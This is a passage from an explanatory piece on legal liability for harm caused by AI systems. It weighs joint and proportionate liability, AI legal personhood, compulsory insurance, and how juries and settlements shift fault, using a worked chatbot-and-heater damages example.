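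If the AI company went bankrupt, joint liability could leave a careless customer with savings to pay the company's share of the damages. Limiting joint liability to businesses would avoid this without weakening victims' protection against users who can't pay.

The proposal also covers only generative AI, so it might not apply to a hiring tool that only scores applications. It cannot restore what a victim loses when the jury shifts the AI's fault onto the victim alone, as some mock jurors did. A vicarious liability rule would address that problem more directly if judges told jurors to treat whatever the AI did as the deployer's own act.

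### Making the AI a legal person

Companies are legal persons, and a legislature could give AI systems the same status. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) opposed the idea in *Of, for, and by the people*, warning that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability and that victims would find it hard to hold the machines to account.

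The heater case shows how the shield would work. Suppose the chatbot is a legal person with $5,000, and each defendant pays only its own share. The jury can now assign 20% of the fault to the chatbot. The shop pays $50,000, which is $20,000 less than if it had to absorb the AI's share. The chatbot pays its $5,000, so the neighbour gets $55,000 instead of $70,000. Under joint and several liability, a shop that was itself at fault would have to cover what the chatbot couldn't pay, but a shop that had taken reasonable care might owe nothing.

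The case for AI personhood starts with people who are harmed by an AI when no human was careless. If each AI had to hold enough money or insurance, these victims could collect from it without proving that a human was at fault. Supporters can add that limited companies already let investors shield their own money, and that most people accept this because it encourages useful risks. Courts can also hold owners personally liable if they abuse the company.

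Compulsory insurance could compensate people harmed by an AI without making the AI a legal person. Many countries require drivers to insure their cars, and this did not require making the car a legal person. Insurance can also encourage the deployer who buys it to take care, whereas a fund held by the AI would do so only if the deployer had to refill it.

A firm can already shield itself from liability by putting its AI into a subsidiary with few assets, but legal personhood for AI could make that shield cheaper and more respectable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who fears that those who profit from AI could avoid liability for the harm it does.

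### What legal rules cannot reach

Juries choose the percentages of fault that legal rules turn into damages, so a juror who thinks better of a company because its AI did the harm can give it less fault. Juries may also adjust their findings to reach a result they like. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where this bars the victim from recovering damages than in states where it only reduces the damages. The states may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the rule caused the difference.

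Most civil cases settle before a jury verdict, and the size of the settlement depends on what each side expects a jury to do. If both sides in the heater case expected jurors to shift the AI's fault to the customer, then under proportionate liability the shop could offer about $50,000 instead of $70,000. Settlements are often confidential, so the public may never learn what happened or who was at fault.

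Many victims never sue. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet Claims Journal reports little litigation over them. Experts suggest that many applicants do not know an AI was involved and that such cases are complicated. Colorado's notices should help applicants learn that an AI was involved, but they will not make it worthwhile to hire a lawyer over a loss as small as Moffatt's.

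Courts cannot make customers as angry at a firm over harm done by an AI as they would be if a person had done it. Higher damages could make up for the firm's smaller loss of reputation, but the laws described here do not make damages higher for an AI's act than for an employee's. At most, they keep the firm's legal costs from falling when an AI does the harm.
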